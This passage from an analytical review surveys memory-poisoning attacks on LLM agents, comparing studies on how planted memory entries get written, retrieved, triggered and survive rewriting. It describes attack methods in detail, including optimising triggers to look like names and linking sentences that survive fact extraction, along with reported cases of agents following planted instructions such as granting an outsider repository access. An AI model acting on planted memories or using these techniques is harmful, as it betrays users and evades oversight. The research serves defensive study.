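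planted record with the same term but a different question: F

benign record with the same question but a different term: W

The planted record ranks higher only if F is smaller than W, so the term must move the embedding more than the question does. A patient number has little effect on the embedding, so W is small on MIMIC-III. A store with more benign records is also more likely to contain several with the user's question about other patients, and those records push the planted ones out of the top k. A drug or product name carries much more of a query's meaning, so a record about toothbrushes will stay close to a new query about toothbrushes even when the store contains many requests for other products.

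The same model explains why planted records can surface on clean queries. If someone asks about another patient with a question the attacker used, the planted record is only W away from the query, which may be closer than most benign records when W is small. An ordinary word with little influence on the embedding is therefore a poor trigger, because retrieval misses the planted record on triggered queries and may return it on clean ones.

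Benign records about the victim term would be stronger competitors, but ordinary users' queries in the MINJA tests never concerned that term. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) included such records in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, using one victim patient, one question and 50 wordings of the attacker's added text. With an empty store, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the store started with six correct records, two of them about the victim patient, success fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

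The two models resisted the attack in different ways. On GPT-4o-mini, injection success fell from 100% to 26.67%, so the agent seldom produced the harmful reasoning. On Llama, injection success stayed near 100%, but the agent followed the correct examples when it answered the victim's question. The store for the Llama test also gained records between attempts, so the original six may not account for the whole change.

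This agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. That method favours short correct queries over longer ones with the attacker's added text, so an agent that uses embeddings might be easier to attack. The attacker also sent only two queries in this test, compared with 15 for each pair in the original. Even so, the result suggests that MINJA's high success rates apply mainly to terms for which the store has no correct records. Users probably mention such terms rarely, and a planted record about a rare term would also go unnoticed the longest.

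This kind of competition also occurs outside medical records. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a memory-poisoning benchmark, reports weaker attacks in stores that already hold long conversation histories.

### Planted records among ordinary ones

AgentPoison places its planted entries in a remote cluster to keep them away from clean queries, but MINJA doesn't separate them. Dong and colleagues took MINJA's attack queries unmodified from the datasets, and the final planted records keep those queries as their keys, so an encoder places the keys where it would place any other ordinary query. They plotted the poisoned store in two dimensions and describe the malicious and benign records as "highly entangled". Such a plot distorts distances and doesn't measure overlap, but the way they built the records makes overlap almost inevitable.

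Planted records can be retrieved selectively without forming a remote cluster, because retrieval depends on rank. If the store contains little else about the victim term, the planted records may be the nearest ones to any query that mentions it, even if they lie in the middle of the ordinary range. Whether they are also retrieved for other queries depends on which other records are near those queries.

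Wang and colleagues tested the consequences in stores with 2,000 benign entries for a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. The percentages below are their results for a plain store, which saves text without rewriting it. Top retrieval is the share of victim queries for which a planted entry ranked first.

| Agent | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, MINJA | Clean accuracy, AgentPoison | Top retrieval, MINJA | Top retrieval, AgentPoison |
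|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 93 | 46 | 92 | 45 | 83 |
| Medical | 93 | 82 | 90 | 6 | 59 |
| Financial | 87 | 44 | 86 | 36 | 43 |

*MemPoison* attributes both of MINJA's weaknesses to overlap, with victim queries retrieving benign entries and benign queries retrieving planted ones. MINJA lowered the personal assistant's accuracy by 47 points, so planted text must have spoiled the answers to about half of the clean queries. AgentPoison's optimised entries lowered accuracy by at most three points on the same agents.

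These losses are much larger than those that Dong and colleagues found on the hospital and shopping datasets, perhaps partly because the two teams planted different things. Wang and colleagues describe their version of MINJA as texts written for particular questions, with long chains of reasoning that lead to wrong answers. In the original hospital tests, the false step named one patient or drug, so a model that retrieved the record for a question about another patient could ignore it as irrelevant. Dong and colleagues did not report how often clean queries retrieved planted records in those tests, so the small loss of accuracy does not show that such retrieval was rare. Wang and colleagues were also comparing MINJA with their own attack, so they had less reason to adapt MINJA as well as possible.

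Planted records are difficult to filter by their embeddings, which overlap with those of harmless records, so Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the text. Given a general instruction to flag risky input, GPT-4o caught 123 of 135 malicious inputs on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On Webshop, it raised no false alarms but caught only 53 of 135 malicious inputs. Given an instruction that described the hospital attack, it caught 131 of 135 on MIMIC-III and none on Webshop.

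### A kind of task as the trigger

An attack may not even need a particular word. In December 2025, Srivastava and He's *MemoryGraft* planted false records of successful work that an agent would reuse whenever a similar task came up. Lin and colleagues describe the attack as working "without a separate trigger", though in the terms used here the kind of task is the trigger.

The target was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The attacker gave it a document that looked like ordinary project notes but contained code, which the agent ran as it read. The code built a persistent memory store with 100 harmless records and ten planted ones. Each planted record paired a plausible request with an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping data checks or sending files to an outside server, and had labels marking the shortcut as validated and safe.

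The agent retrieves the three best records by keyword matching and the three best by embedding similarity, then merges the two lists. A planted record needs to rank highly in only one of them. Srivastava and He ran 12 handwritten queries, which retrieved 48 records, 23 of them planted. The poisoned retrieval proportion was 47.9%, although planted records made up only 9.1% of the store.

Most of the queries, which Srivastava and He present as common data-analysis work, already ask for a shortcut. One asks the agent to skip schema validation, and another asks it to bypass failing quality checks. According to an appendix, the queries express the same intents as the planted records in different words. The 47.9% therefore measures retrieval when the trigger is present. The experiment included no unrelated tasks or requests for careful work, so it cannot show how often clean queries retrieve the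 planted records.

*MemoryGraft* also measured only retrieval. It claims that the agent adopts the unsafe practices and that its behavior drifts across sessions, but reports no usage rate to support this. An agent might well skip validation when a user asks it to, whatever its memory contains. The researchers also set up the competition between harmless and planted records themselves, since both came from the same document.

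How long such a record stays dormant depends on how often the task comes up. An agent that mainly cleans data would retrieve advice on cleaning data almost daily. Whatever the task, the attacker would not need to optimise a phrase or insert it into the user's request.

An entry can therefore be retrieved selectively without an artificial trigger or an isolated cluster of embeddings. Without that isolation, though, it may also affect responses to clean queries, depending on the other records in the store and whether the model ignores the entry when it doesn't apply. The same planted record could affect those responses in one store but not in another.

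## How quiet is a planted memory in unrelated conversations?

MINJA's planted records could disturb clean queries because they looked like every other record in the store. Personal assistants often keep simpler entries of a sentence or two about the user, such as a favourite brand or a preferred way of preparing invoices. The natural trigger for a false entry of this kind is its own subject. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) planted such entries and counted how often assistants retrieved them and acted on them in later sessions, on related and unrelated topics.

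### From a document to a later session

The attacker in this study controls only a document, such as a web page or report, that the user asks the assistant to read. They can't read or edit the memory store, and they never talk to the assistant. Text in the document leads the assistant to save a false statement about the user. The document is absent from later sessions, so only the stored entry can affect them.

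For the attack to work, the assistant must write the entry, a later session must retrieve it, and the assistant must then act on it. The overall success rate is the product of three rates:

end-to-end success = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given written and retrieved)

The last two terms are the retrieval and usage rates. A language model judged usage from the transcript alone, and there was no comparison run without the planted entry. The usage rates on related topics may therefore be somewhat too high, because an assistant might recommend a well-known brand of stand mixer whatever its memory contains.

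To test memory writing, Pulipaka and colleagues paired 700 goals with 700 documents from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, patents and computer code. 500 of these are behaviour goals, which concern what the assistant says. The aim is to plant a false preference, belief or personal detail, such as that the user prefers Pepsi to Coca-Cola. The other 200 are agent-action goals, which concern what the assistant does with its tools, such as calculating every sales commission at a base rate of 3%.

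The six models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models managed their own memory, they saved the planted behaviour entry for 64.2% (Claude) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of documents. For agent actions, the range was 6.5% (Claude) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4).

The tests of later sessions used 200 goals of each kind, half with a related session and half with an unrelated one, so each model faced 100 sessions in each of the four conditions. For behaviour goals, a session was a conversation with three to six user messages. The unrelated conversations began with queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model wrote the related ones to touch on the subject of the goal, and a second model discarded any that revealed the goal.

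For agent actions, a session was one request in a simulated workspace containing task files and a memory file. The researchers created the unrelated sessions by shuffling requests and task files among the workspaces. The goals came from 22 kinds of work, such as recruitment and server administration, so about one shuffled pair in twenty would involve the same kind of work by chance. A few of the unrelated agent sessions may therefore have been somewhat related.

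For these sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save the goals and used whatever wording it stored. If a model refused, they used another model's wording. They didn't reuse entries from the writing test because a model that resisted the documents would have left too few to study. The retrieval and usage rates therefore describe entries already in the store, including some that the model being tested would have refused to save.

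### Related and unrelated topics

In the main results, a separate language model, GPT-OSS-20B, handles retrieval. It reads the user's query and all stored entries, then passes on those it classifies as useful. To measure usage, the researchers put the planted entry in the prompt in every session, whether or not GPT-OSS-20B would have chosen it. The ranges below are percentages across the six models.

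| Goal | Later session | Retrieval rate | Usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Related | 90–95 | 42–85 |
| Behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8 | 0–6 |
| Agent action | Related | 94–98 | 60–89 |
| Agent action | Unrelated | 13–18 | 6–17 |

How often the selector passes on a planted preference and how often the assistant uses it both depend strongly on the topic. In unrelated conversations, the selector rarely passed the preference on, and the assistant usually ignored it even when it was in the prompt. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ignored it in all 100 unrelated conversations, though with a sample of that size, the true rate of use could still be about 3%.

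The 60–89% range is easy to misread because *Hidden in Memory* describes it in three ways: as a usage rate in the results, a retrieval rate in the introduction, and a share of successful injections in the conference abstract.

No part of the attack was designed to keep the entry quiet. Pulipaka and colleagues optimise only for retrieval on the intended topic. A language model proposes rewordings m′ of the planted statement m, and the search looks for

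the m′ with the highest average over q of similarity(m′, q), such that m′ means the same as m

where q runs over a set of likely future queries on the subject. The objective has no penalty for similarity to other queries. A statement about soft drinks is already unlike a question about tax law, so its ordinary meaning does much of the work that AgentPoison had to do by optimisation.

Pulipaka and colleagues find that assistants use a planted entry when it looks like helpful context, such as a health condition that should shape a meal plan. The assistant can then follow the entry and still appear to be answering the user's question. In an unrelated conversation, the entry doesn't look helpful, so the assistant is less likely to use it. Agent-action entries are harder to dismiss as irrelevant, perhaps because an instruction about how to finish documents or run backups could apply to many kinds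 of work.

Assistants also rarely mentioned the entries they ignored. In agent sessions where the model did not act on the planted entry, five of the six models openly refused it in only 1 to 12 of roughly 100 sessions, while Claude did so in 49 of 134. Users of the other models would usually have had no sign that the entry was there, and it would have stayed in the memory store for a later session.

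### All three stages together

Multiplying the unrelated rates in the table would underestimate how often the entry has an effect. The usage rate covers all unrelated sessions, but the selector chooses the entry in sessions where it looks most relevant, and the assistant is more likely to act on it in those sessions. For Gemini and agent actions, multiplying gives about 2% (13% × 17%), but when Pulipaka and colleagues followed entries that Gemini had actually written, it acted on 5 of 66 (7.6%) in unrelated sessions.

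Their coupled analysis calculates success rates over all attempts, including those in which the assistant never wrote the entry. It covers five models and excludes DeepSeek. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded end to end, first with the selector and then with all stored memories in the prompt.

| Goal | Later session | With the selector | All memories in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
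| Behaviour | Related | 41.0–73.9 | 41.0–80.0 |
| Behaviour | Unrelated | 0.0–1.0 | 0.0–5.0 |
| Agent action | Related | 3.0–66.0 | 3.0–68.0 |
| Agent action | Unrelated | 0.0–5.0 | 0.0–11.0 |

Claude had the lowest agent-action rate, at 3%. In the related condition, it stored only three of the 100 planted entries and later acted on all three. Its low rate therefore comes from refusing to store the rest, and is almost no evidence of how quiet they would be once stored.

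When all memories are in the prompt, only the model's judgement keeps it from acting on an irrelevant entry. Pulipaka and colleagues say that ChatGPT and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, work this way. Across the five models, assistants acted on the planted entry in 39 of 500 unrelated agent sessions with all memories in the prompt, and in 13 of 500 with the selector. For behaviour goals, the counts were 10 and 2. The selector therefore prevented most of the remaining effects on unrelated topics, while success on related topics changed little.

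### Embedding retrieval is a weaker filter

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested plain embedding retrieval, which always returns some entries, whereas the selector can return none. With stores of 40 to 60 entries, it returned the planted behaviour entry in 3% to 6% of unrelated conversations when retrieving five entries (k = 5) and in 34% to 44% when retrieving fifteen (k = 15). Random selection from stores of that size would return it about 8% to 13% of the time with k = 5 and 25% to 38% with k = 15. Retrieval by similarity therefore returned the entry less often than chance would with k = 5, but not with k = 15.

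Agent-action entries were retrieved in 98% to 99% of unrelated sessions even with k = 5. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to requests to an agent being close in meaning to planted operational instructions. The store's other entries may also have contributed, since they were harmless user memories taken from an earlier benchmark. If few of them concerned office work, the planted instruction would have been among the nearest entries to almost any work request. A store full of genuine notes on office procedures would give it more competition, as correct hospital records did for MINJA.

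An entry that reaches 98% of unrelated prompts isn't dormant as defined earlier, though it may still be quiet. The researchers estimated the end-to-end rates for embedding retrieval instead of measuring them, so it's less certain how quiet the entry is. Their highest estimate for unrelated agent sessions is 27.5%, for Gemini. It assumes that Gemini acts on the entry as often as it did in the 12 sessions where the selector had judged the entry relevant. When all memories were in the prompt, Gemini's end-to-end rate was 7%. That figure is probably the better guide, because embedding retrieval returned the entry in every session, which is closer to having all memories in the prompt.

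### How much the unrelated sessions matter

As in the earlier refund example, unrelated sessions can contribute more to the activation rate than related ones. Adding up the five models' agent sessions with the selector, and counting only entries that the assistant had written, gives these shares:

related: 257 of 311, or 83%

unrelated: 13 of 314, or 4%

If 2% of an agent's tasks are related to the entry, related tasks contribute 0.02 × 0.83, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the activation rate, and unrelated tasks contribute 0.98 × 0.04, or about 3.9 points. Unrelated tasks would account for most activations unless at least about one task in twenty was related. For behaviour entries, the activation rates are 64% in related conversations and 0.4% in unrelated ones, so the equivalent threshold is about one conversation in 150. These thresholds are rough because the unrelated rates are based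 on 13 cases and 2 cases.

Many real conversations are also only partly related to a planted memory. A user whose agent has a planted preference for Pepsi in its memory might ask for help with a birthday party, a restaurant menu or a list of stocks to buy. The study's related conversations were written around the planted goal, and its unrelated behaviour conversations were chosen to have no connection with it. It is still unknown how often an entry affects the many conversations in between, and that could change the activation rate more than any difference among the models.

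### Delay between planting and triggering

An agent may refuse a malicious instruction when it first reads it on a web page, yet follow the same instruction when it later appears in the agent's own notes. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 474 scenarios in four versions each, or 1,896 cases. In the direct version, the agent reads the hostile text and must carry out the harmful action within the same request. In the other three, the text first enters the session context, the agent's memory or a skill (a reusable set of written instructions for a type of task). A second, harmless request then acts as the trigger.

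Li and colleagues compared three kinds of attack. The first stores an instruction, the second stores an instruction that also requires the agent to get missing details from the user, and the third corrupts a saved fact, such as a product's identifier in an online shop. They judged each attack's success using fixed rules in code that checked which tools the agent called, in what order and with what values. The table gives the mean success rate over seven models, in per cent.

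| Attack | Direct | Session context | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

The average success rate, weighted by the number of cases, is about 8% for direct attacks and 35% for attacks through memory. A model's resistance to direct attacks did not reliably predict its resistance to stored instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6.2% of direct instructions but 92.6% of those stored in a skill. GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of direct instructions and 35.2% of those in memory, but none of those left only in the session context.

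Part of the difference may come from wording, since the researchers wrote a separate template for each kind of storage and another for the direct attack. Corrupted facts have an advantage that doesn't depend on wording, because they contain no suspicious instruction when the agent uses them. In one simulated case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product whose details it had saved. The agent called the right tool, but with a product identifier the attacker had supplied.

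These results provide little evidence about whether planted memories stay quiet in unrelated conversations. Li and colleagues told agents that had a memory to read all of it at the start of every request, so retrieval could not filter out the planted entry. Many of the stored instructions also applied to the next request whatever its subject. In one trace, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent followed a note planted in a location skill, asking for the details of a private code repository and giving an outsider access to it before returning the coffee shops. Using the skill was enough to trigger this action, even though it was unrelated to the user's request.

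The study shows that an entry can fail at one trigger and work at the next, so a single failed trigger is weak evidence that the entry is harmless. With stored instructions, agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. When Qwen3.5-Plus or Qwen3.5-Flash had written the entry but not carried out the attack, Li and colleagues triggered it again in a new session. Cumulative success among the written entries rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for Qwen3.5-Plus and from 8.5% to 18.3% for the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash. For instructions stored in skills, it rose by less than two percentage points on either model.

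Most of the tests ran with simulated tools. Li and colleagues repeated 150 scenarios on each of two models in OpenCode, a coding agent, with working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% on DeepSeek-V3.2, so its success did not depend on the simulation.

### Planted recommendations outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant entries of this kind. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The button opens the assistant with a pre-filled prompt that also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Free software makes these buttons easy to add. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in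 links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves.

The closest laboratory counterpart is the set of product-promotion goals in *Hidden in Memory*. When these entries were in the prompt, they influenced an average of 41.5% of conversations across six models, in a test that mixed related and unrelated topics about equally. Microsoft's report counts attempts but gives no figures for how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later answers changed. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

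The wording of the prompts suggests how quiet the entries would be if an assistant saved them. One is an instruction to treat a financial blog as the best source on cryptocurrency and finance, which would matter only when the user asked about money. Another is an instruction to remember an education company as a trusted source for citations, with no limit on the subject. An assistant could find that entry relevant whenever it needed a citation, so the entry might affect many more conversations and be easier for the user to notice.

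## Do planted entries last as the memory grows and is rewritten?

A planted entry meant for a rare query must still be in the store, in a usable form, when that query arrives. Most experiments so far tested the entry soon after planting it. Before the query arrives, a working agent keeps saving new entries, and many memory systems also consolidate the store by merging, summarising or rewriting its contents. Any of these steps could lose the planted text, push it down the ranking or copy it into other entries.

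*MemoryDojo*, the benchmark mentioned earlier in which attacks were weaker in well-filled stores, follows a single planted text through this process. It contains 155 trajectories of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and an agent carries out one task per session. Each session starts with a fresh context window, so only the memory store connects it to earlier ones. In one session, usually the first, the attacker adds an instruction to a tool result such as an email, for example to transfer $10 to a certain account or to recommend a certain hotel. The attacker does nothing after that.

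The researchers ran the agent with five memory systems. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links related notes. Graphiti extracts entities and their relations into a graph. Letta keeps some text in every prompt and searches the rest. Mem0 extracts short facts, and Memora links extracted facts to the full episodes they came from. In the main tests, the agent and the memory systems all used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

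### Persistence and propagation

When planted content surfaces in a later session, *MemoryDojo* calls it persistence if retrieval returns an original entry, and propagation if retrieval returns a later entry carrying the same content. An original entry is one that the memory system created or changed in the session where the agent read the attacker's text. Propagation can begin when the agent obeys the planted instruction, for example by sending the attacker's email. The record of that session then describes the email as part of the job, and the memory system saves the record as new experience. The system can also copy the instruction into a harmless entry while rewriting that entry.

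Let N be the number of later sessions in which retrieval returns any planted content. The benchmark divides these sessions into three shares:

persistence only = sessions with original entries and no later copies / N

propagation only = sessions with later copies and no original entries / N

both = sessions with original entries and later copies / N

The table gives results, in per cent, for the 93 trajectories that stay within one kind of work. Before these runs, a stronger model reworded the instruction over several rounds, separately for each memory system, to make it affect more of the later tasks.

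| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Later tasks affected | Persistence only | Propagation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4 | 44.0 | 37.2 | 13.3 | 49.6 |
| Graphiti | 30.6 | 9.3 | 62.7 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Letta | 72.2 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 0.6 | 52.9 |
| Mem0 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 53.9 | 4.3 | 41.7 |
| Memora | 92.8 | 29.8 | 47.7 | 12.5 | 39.8 |

An original entry was present in 82% to 99% of the sessions where planted content surfaced ("persistence only" and "both" combined). Copies usually appeared alongside the original rather than replacing it. They were more common with the more effective, reworded instruction, appearing in 37% to 63% of these sessions, compared with 18% to 40% with the original wording.

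A dormant entry would probably leave fewer copies, because an agent that never acts on an instruction never saves a record of doing so. Its survival would depend mainly on the original entry. *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved text out of the session records it saves, but a system that saved whole prompts might copy even entries the agent ignored.

The persistence measure counts an original entry only when retrieval returns it, so it can't distinguish a dormant entry that never ranks high enough to be returned from one that the system deleted. A falling retrieval rate is therefore weak evidence that planted text is gone. In one banking run with Graphiti, the stored episode contained the attacker's text word for word, but the relation facts that retrieval returned did not include it.

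### Later sessions and fuller stores

Another 31 trajectories mix all four kinds of work and contain 5 to 60 sessions each, with an average of 22. The researchers ran each one with four different instructions, for 124 runs per memory system. With four of the five systems, the share of tasks affected was lower from the 31st session after planting onward than in the first ten sessions, and retrieval mostly fell too. Only the six longest trajectories continue that far, so the late figures partly reflect a different set of tasks.

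Letta was the exception. It affected about 15% of tasks at every distance, with a retrieval rate above 50%, which fits its practice of keeping a core block of text in every prompt. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found a similar advantage for memory that is always loaded. They attacked two open-source agents that ran on the same model. Hermes loads its persistent memory into the prompt at the start of each session, and a successfully written entry affected 64.7% of later sessions on a related subject. OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, had a rate of 17.4%. (Pulipaka and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading all its memories, so the two teams may have tested different versions or settings.)

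*MemoryDojo* also tests what happens when the memory store already holds a lot of content. Before the first task, the memory system processed an average of 48 harmless recorded conversations between a user and an assistant (about 500 messages). The agent then ran the same 31 mixed trajectories. The table compares these runs with those that started with an empty store. "Tasks" is the percentage of later tasks in which the agent followed the attacker's instruction, and "runs" is the percentage of runs in which it did so at least once.

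| Memory system | Retrieval rate, empty start | Tasks, empty start | Runs, empty start | Retrieval rate, after history | Tasks, after history | Runs, after history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 8.2 | 46.8 | 38.0 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 2.7 | 25.0 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 14.3 | 37.9 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 6.4 | 32.3 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 8.4 | 60.5 | 44.2 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

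The history barely changed how often the systems stored the instruction. Mem0 stored it in about half the runs in both conditions, and the other four systems stored it in more than 95%. With A-MEM and Memora, the agent also acted on the instruction after about 12% of retrievals in both conditions. Nearly all of the decline for these two systems therefore came from retrieving the planted entries less often, because harmless entries displaced them.

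This dilution resembles MINJA's decline on one hospital dataset as ordinary queries accumulated. It is also consistent with Sunil and colleagues' finding that six correct records in the store were enough to defeat most attacks on their health-record agent. When they doubled the attack queries from two to four, the success rate did not change significantly.

Letta's result is harder to explain by dilution alone, because the agent did not act on the instruction even in the 7.9% of sessions where retrieval returned it. The researchers suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core block and how it summarises new material. In a separate test that supports this, planting the reworded instruction halfway through the single-domain trajectories instead of at the start cut the share of later tasks affected from 46.3% to 6.7% with Letta, but raised it slightly with Mem0, from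 21.0% to 25.0%. An attacker who reaches a Letta store early seems to have a large advantage. Letta's zero result comes from 124 runs, so the true share of affected runs could still be about 2%.

### The rate per task and the rate per trajectory

After the conversation history, Memora's planted instruction affected 5.32% of later tasks but 45.16% of trajectories. The first rate estimates how often a given task goes wrong, and the second estimates how often an agent goes wrong at least once over a stretch of work.

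If every later task had an independent 5.32% chance of being affected, the chance of at least one effect in a trajectory of average length, with 21 tasks after the planting, would be

1 − (1 − 0.0532)^21 = 0.68

The observed 45% is well below this 68%, which suggests that the effects cluster in some trajectories and leave others untouched. The comparison is rough because the trajectories vary so much in length. Fifteen of the 31 have 15 sessions or fewer, which leaves few chances for an effect. Applying the formula to each trajectory's actual length and averaging the results gives 59%, or about 73 of the 124 runs, but the agent carried out the instruction in only 56. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance if the runs were independent, but they reuse the same task sequences. In those 56 runs, the instruction affected about two and a half tasks on average.

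The clustering is much stronger for Letta with an empty start. The planted instruction affected 14.3% of tasks. By the same calculation, 84% of runs should have been affected, but only 37.9% were, with nearly eight affected tasks in each. This is probably because an instruction that enters the core block appears in every later prompt, while one that stays outside it has much less influence.

It is also possible that some of the four instructions work better than others, or that one success leaves copies that make the next more likely. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate these causes. Whatever the cause, the average rate per task overstates the risk for most stores and understates it for the few where the instruction keeps succeeding.

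### Payloads built to act

*MemoryDojo* is a better test of whether planted entries survive than of whether they stay dormant, because it selected the wording that affected the most later tasks. An attacker who wants a dormant entry would select wording that affects almost no tasks until the trigger appears.

In the mixed trajectories with an empty start, A-MEM returned planted content in 82.0% of tasks within the instruction's own domain and 66.0% of tasks outside it. For Memora, the figures were 84.0% and 71.2%. Content retrieved this often for unrelated tasks is not dormant, but the agent rarely acted on it. Outside the domain, the agent carried out the instruction in only 3.5% of tasks with A-MEM and 3.2% with Memora, compared with 22.3% and 24.0% within it.

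A dormant entry might last longer than these or not as long. An entry about a rare subject has to outrank others only when that subject comes up, and a store may gain thousands of new entries with none of them about it. But a dormant entry would also leave fewer copies to replace the original if the system deleted or garbled it.

### What extraction removes

*MemPoison*, the attack by Wang and colleagues, is closer to a dormant entry because it stays inactive until a trigger appears. They designed it for memory systems that store extracted facts, often reworded, instead of whole conversations.

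Wang and colleagues identify three ways that extraction breaks older attacks. The extractor may drop a strange trigger phrase as noise. It may store the trigger and the harmful content as separate facts, so that a query with the trigger retrieves only the trigger. Or it may reword the trigger, so that the victim's query no longer matches the stored text closely enough to retrieve it.

The table shows the effect on attack success, in per cent, as a range across the same three agents used to compare MINJA with AgentPoison. LangMem is a memory component for the agent framework LangChain.

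| Attack | Plain store | A-MEM | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72 | 6–31 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| MINJA | 6–45 | 11–26 | 1–3 | 3–14 |
| *MemPoison*'s trigger placed beside the payload | 48–91 | 10–18 | 0 | 0 |
| *MemPoison* in full | 92–99 | 89–90 | 77–83 | 91–95 |

The third and fourth rows use the same optimised trigger. In the full attack, a linking sentence makes the trigger and the harmful content depend on each other, so an extractor tends to keep them as one fact. Without that sentence, Mem0 still stored both parts in about half the attempts, but it lost the association that made them dangerous, and the poisoned memory never ranked first for a query with the trigger.

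To protect the trigger from rewording, Wang and colleagues make it look like a name, since a model that rewrites text usually leaves names alone. A separate model that recognises names in text scores each candidate, and the search minimises

entity loss = − average over trigger tokens of log p(token is part of a name)

A trigger that didn't resemble a name ranked first in about 72% of triggered queries, compared with 98% for one that did. Three-token triggers worked best. Extractors paraphrased or compressed longer ones more often.

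Other attacks show the same contrast between verbatim and rewritten memory. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports success in about 77% of trials when the agent kept its history verbatim, but in no more than about 15% when it condensed that history into reflections or lessons.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their planted entry would last. In stores of 1,000 to 7,000 harmless entries, a single planted entry ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries. They also ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation after planting the entry and applied one kind of memory maintenance at a time. Between 10 and 40 rounds, attack success fell from 96% to 92% under consolidation, from 96% to 95% under updating, and from 95% to 90% under forgetting. With test sets of 100 questions, drops this small could be due to chance.

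Ordinary memories fared worse than planted ones under consolidation. Accuracy on clean queries fell from 93% to 81% over the same forty rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to summaries that merge related details or add unsupported ones. A sentence engineered to survive rewriting can evidently outlast the harmless facts around it. However, forty rounds is a short test for an entry that might lie dormant for months. The forgetting result also depends partly on the attacker being free to present the entry as important.

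### How consolidation changes an entry's scope

Rewriting can also leave an entry in the store but change when it applies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied this with no attacker involved. They took 19 problems from a set based on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. A model then turned correct solutions to those same problems into written lessons. When it did so in a single pass, GPT-5.4 still solved every problem. When it revised the lessons after each problem, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of them by the tenth round, or 10 of 19. (The paper gives the failure rate as 54% in its abstract and 46% in its text; 9 of 19 is 47%.)

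The source material was correct in both cases, so the repeated rewriting did the damage. Zhang and colleagues describe one cause that is directly relevant to dormancy. A summary can drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, and the lesson then interferes with related tasks. For example, an entry might tell an agent to skip the address check for orders from one warehouse. If a rewrite leaves out the warehouse, the instruction survives but applies to every order, so it would affect many more tasks and be much easier to notice.

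These rewrites are also hard to predict. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) reports that Mem0 and a similar system, MemU, store less information as sessions grow longer and denser, and that the decline isn't steady. Whether a detail survives may therefore depend on what else happened in the same session.

### Spread through summaries

When a model summarises a whole session, every sentence it reads can influence the summary. Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra that records which pieces of conversation the model could see when it wrote each memory. If a piece is deleted, LinEra also erases every memory the model wrote while it could see that piece. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked on four turns at a time. These figures are upper limits on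 how far planted text could spread, since a model may see a sentence without using it, but they show that the limit is much higher when summaries cover more text.

Entries derived from a planted entry can matter more than the original. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which an agent distilled new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it. They also describe an experiment in which agents sometimes stored a user's claim in more confident terms than the user had used. A planted claim could gain authority in the same way.

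Repetition may help planted text get into a summary. Dash and colleagues placed the same malicious statement in several inputs, either word for word or in paraphrase, and let the agent compress its history into memory. Hermes saved the statement in 85.2% of cases and OpenClaw in 45.1%. In a test of the agents' normal memory policy, Hermes saved a fabricated fact written to look like ordinary knowledge in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%. The two tests used different texts and routes into memory, so repetition may account for only part of the difference.

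### Expiry by age or disuse

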